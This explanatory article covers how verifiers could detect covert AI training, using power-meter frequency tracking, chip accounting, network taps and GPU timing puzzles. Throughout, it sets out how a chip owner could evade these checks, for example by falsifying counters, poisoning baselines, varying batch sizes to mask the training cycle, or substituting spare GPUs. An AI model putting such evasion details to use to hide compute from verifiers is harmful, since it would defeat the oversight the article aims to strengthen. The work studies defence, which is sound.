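Some distortions also require tampering with more devices than others. An owner would have to falsify the counts from at least half of a cluster's chips to halve the cluster's reported operations. Limits on how many chips may connect are more fragile. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could link clusters that should be separate. Cankaya and colleagues propose that network taps hash traffic as it passes, so that the owner cannot rewrite the record after learning which parts the verifier wants to check.

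An owner can also disguise training without tampering with the readings, by changing its timing or intensity or mixing it with other work. Counters then accurately record the altered pattern. Allocation records do not change, because the job still holds the same chips for the same hours.

A false baseline can make a detector at any layer miss training. In Kimpson's tests, once training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one run in which training shared the chip with inference. It still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple control test.

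Unmonitored chips produce no readings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the power draw of a site with 100 H100s as about 100 kilowatts, so 10,000 would need about 10 megawatts. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount, so a large electricity bill would not identify a hidden AI cluster. Smaller sites can also resemble hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses.

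For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and use cameras to check that none leave. Because several small sites could train one model together, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

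The verifier would then account for the chips' time by checking the owner's list of the work they did. The chip-hours left unverified must be too few for a run that breaks the rules. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak. A fleet of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so the verifier would have to account for at least 92 per cent of them to rule out such a run. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

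### The cost of disguising training

An owner can probably disguise training from any single detector, so the resources a disguise requires matter more than whether one exists. Training requires energy for backward passes, which usually account for two-thirds of its arithmetic, and for updating the weights. An owner can delay this work or surround it with other work, but cannot leave it out and still get the same model.

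Most disguises therefore slow training, as Gargiulo and Kulp found on a single GPU, or make it learn less from each operation. The other kinds of distortion have neither effect. A run can train at full speed on hidden chips or with counters that give false readings. Independent meters and chip tracking are valuable partly because they remove these options and leave the owner with disguises that slow training.

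### Following the training cycle in a building's power

In an October 2026 study, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power traces to estimate what a chip owner would have to give up to hide a data centre's main job from a single power meter on the whole site. In each simulation, the main job had nine-tenths of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training a model or serving one, and the detector had to identify which from five minutes of readings.

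The detector looks for the roughly one-second training cycle. The cycle's length wanders, so the detector follows it with a Viterbi tracker, a method that researchers also use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves:

1. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median strength in that frame.
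3. It finds the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies while changing frequency as little as possible.

The score of a path is

V = (1/N) × [ΣLⱼ − Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the index of the frequency that the path occupies in frame j, and Lⱼ is the logarithm of that frequency's relative strength. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies. Training produces a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Serving produces scattered peaks, which a path can join only by making many jumps. In one example, a serving trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

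Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the serving traces would cause a false alarm. The tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the cycle wandered widely. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the cycle was steady, but only 23 per cent when it wandered moderately. The tracker needs at least two meter readings a second.

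They then tested eight ways to hide training, at 46 settings in all. The tracker detected at least 95 per cent of runs at 43 of the settings. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24 per cent of the five-minute windows, and the setting that hid the most made training take about 2.6 times as long. Large variations in the amount of work per step were much more effective. The table compares two versions of this method.

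| | Stronger disguise | Weaker disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computation to reach the same loss | 93% | 267% |

Neither version reduced the number of tokens that the chips processed per second. The cost came from slower learning, because a model gains less and less from each extra piece of text in a single update. A standard approximation is that an update on a batch of size B makes

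B / (B + B₀)

of the progress that an update on unlimited data would make, where B₀ depends on the model and data. In these tests, the normal batch was 8 units and B₀ was about 14, so a normal update made 36 per cent of the possible progress. A batch eight times as large would make 82 per cent, or 2.3 times the progress for eight times the computation.

Retuning the training settings reduced the overhead of the stronger disguise only from 93 to 81 per cent. But Kimpson and colleagues measured these overheads on a language model with just 30 million parameters, trained on one A100. They could be quite different for a frontier model.

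### Watching for a whole day

A 1 per cent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest data centre would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows. For each one, they calculated p, the chance that ordinary serving would score at least as high. They then multiplied together the values of

1 / (2√p)

and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. For an honest operator the multiplier averages 1, which keeps the chance of ever reaching 1,000 to at most one in a thousand if the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

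With the stronger disguise, 13 per cent of training runs went undetected for the whole day. Nearly all of these would probably remain undetected with longer monitoring, because their scores were too close to those of ordinary serving for the evidence to build up. But the disguise would stretch a 100-day run to about 193 days on the same chips, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to discover it.

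Nobody has tested the tracker on a real data centre. Its false-alarm rate there would depend on how closely real serving resembles the simulated serving. The study also doesn't cover training that doesn't follow a regular cycle in the expected range, or energy storage that smooths the load before it reaches the meter.

Other periodic loads can also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, a model serving requests at regular intervals, and an oscillating power controller. They gave the traces to three classifiers, two of which used the tracker's score along with other features. Each classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of each load's traces as training. The power controller on a real A100 also produced an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second when its load varied. A verifier could list each building's known oscillations,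 but would need access to the hardware.

### Timing tests on untrusted machines

Where a verifier cannot install a meter, it could try to learn something from the machine itself. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues propose four tests for cases where neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. The verifier sends a fresh random puzzle, then checks the answer and how long it took. Each puzzle uses a different part of the GPU:

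- **Hash search.** The GPU tries many inputs until one produces a suitable hash. This occupies its memory and general arithmetic units.
- **Sequential calculation.** The GPU works through long chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up a chain.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large tables of numbers, which occupies its tensor cores.
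- **Memory check.** The verifier stores random data in the GPU's memory and later asks for a hash that depends on it. If the owner has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for other work, the answer arrives late.

Monfared and colleagues ran the tests on two Nvidia GPUs, a T4 and an H100, while the chips were running language models. Larger models generally delayed the answers more. The memory check gave the clearest result. With 60 GB of data stored on the H100, moving it out of the GPU's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. Running a model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

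The first three tests use extra power and slow the chip's real work when they run continuously. The memory check avoids most of that overhead by running at random times, but the 60 GB it uses is about three-quarters of an H100's memory. The check therefore seems better suited to confirming that a chip is idle than to monitoring one that is training or serving a large model.

Monfared and colleagues report no error rates and do not claim to prove what a chip computed. Their tests also accept answers from any GPU of the same model. An owner with spare chips might therefore pass the tests without revealing what the monitored chip was doing.

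### Whether the layers protect one another

Baker and colleagues describe their six lines of verification as "largely independent", and a similar argument applies to hardware readings. An owner can falsify one record fairly easily, but a convincing false account has to match the energy, traffic and allocation records.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and draws about 10 megawatts at full load. If the scheduler's log shows half the chips idle while an independent meter reads close to 10 megawatts, the log is probably wrong. The owner could then claim that all the chips were serving a chatbot. At the serving speed that Cankaya estimated for 256 GPUs, 10,000 would send out nearly 4 GB of answers a second. If taps on the outgoing links recorded only a tenth of that, the owner would have to explain the gap. Long prompts with short answers could account for it, but the verifier could ask to see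 the prompts.

How much the layers help depends on who controls them. Suppose a verifier checks the owner's account against scheduler records, switch records and the verifier's own meter, and each check would miss a false account one time in five. If the checks were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But an owner who runs both the scheduler and the switches can make their records agree with the false account. Only the meter could then expose it, and the meter would miss it 20 per cent of the time. Moving one source out of the owner's control could therefore improve detection more than adding several that the owner still runs.

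Two readings can also mislead in the same way even when nobody has falsified either. Filler work, for example, inflates both operation counts and energy readings, so the two would agree. Traffic between chips would be a better cross-check, because filler work doesn't need to exchange gradients.

No published study appears to have tested energy, traffic and allocation records together against an owner trying to falsify all three. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's own power readings with a smart plug, but only on one desktop computer. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* combines a power meter with only one other check, re-running the declared work, which helps little unless the verifier also knows the clock speed. It leaves studying several simultaneous measurements to future work. The 0.8 per cent in the example is therefore a best case, and nobody knows how close a real data centre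 could come to it.
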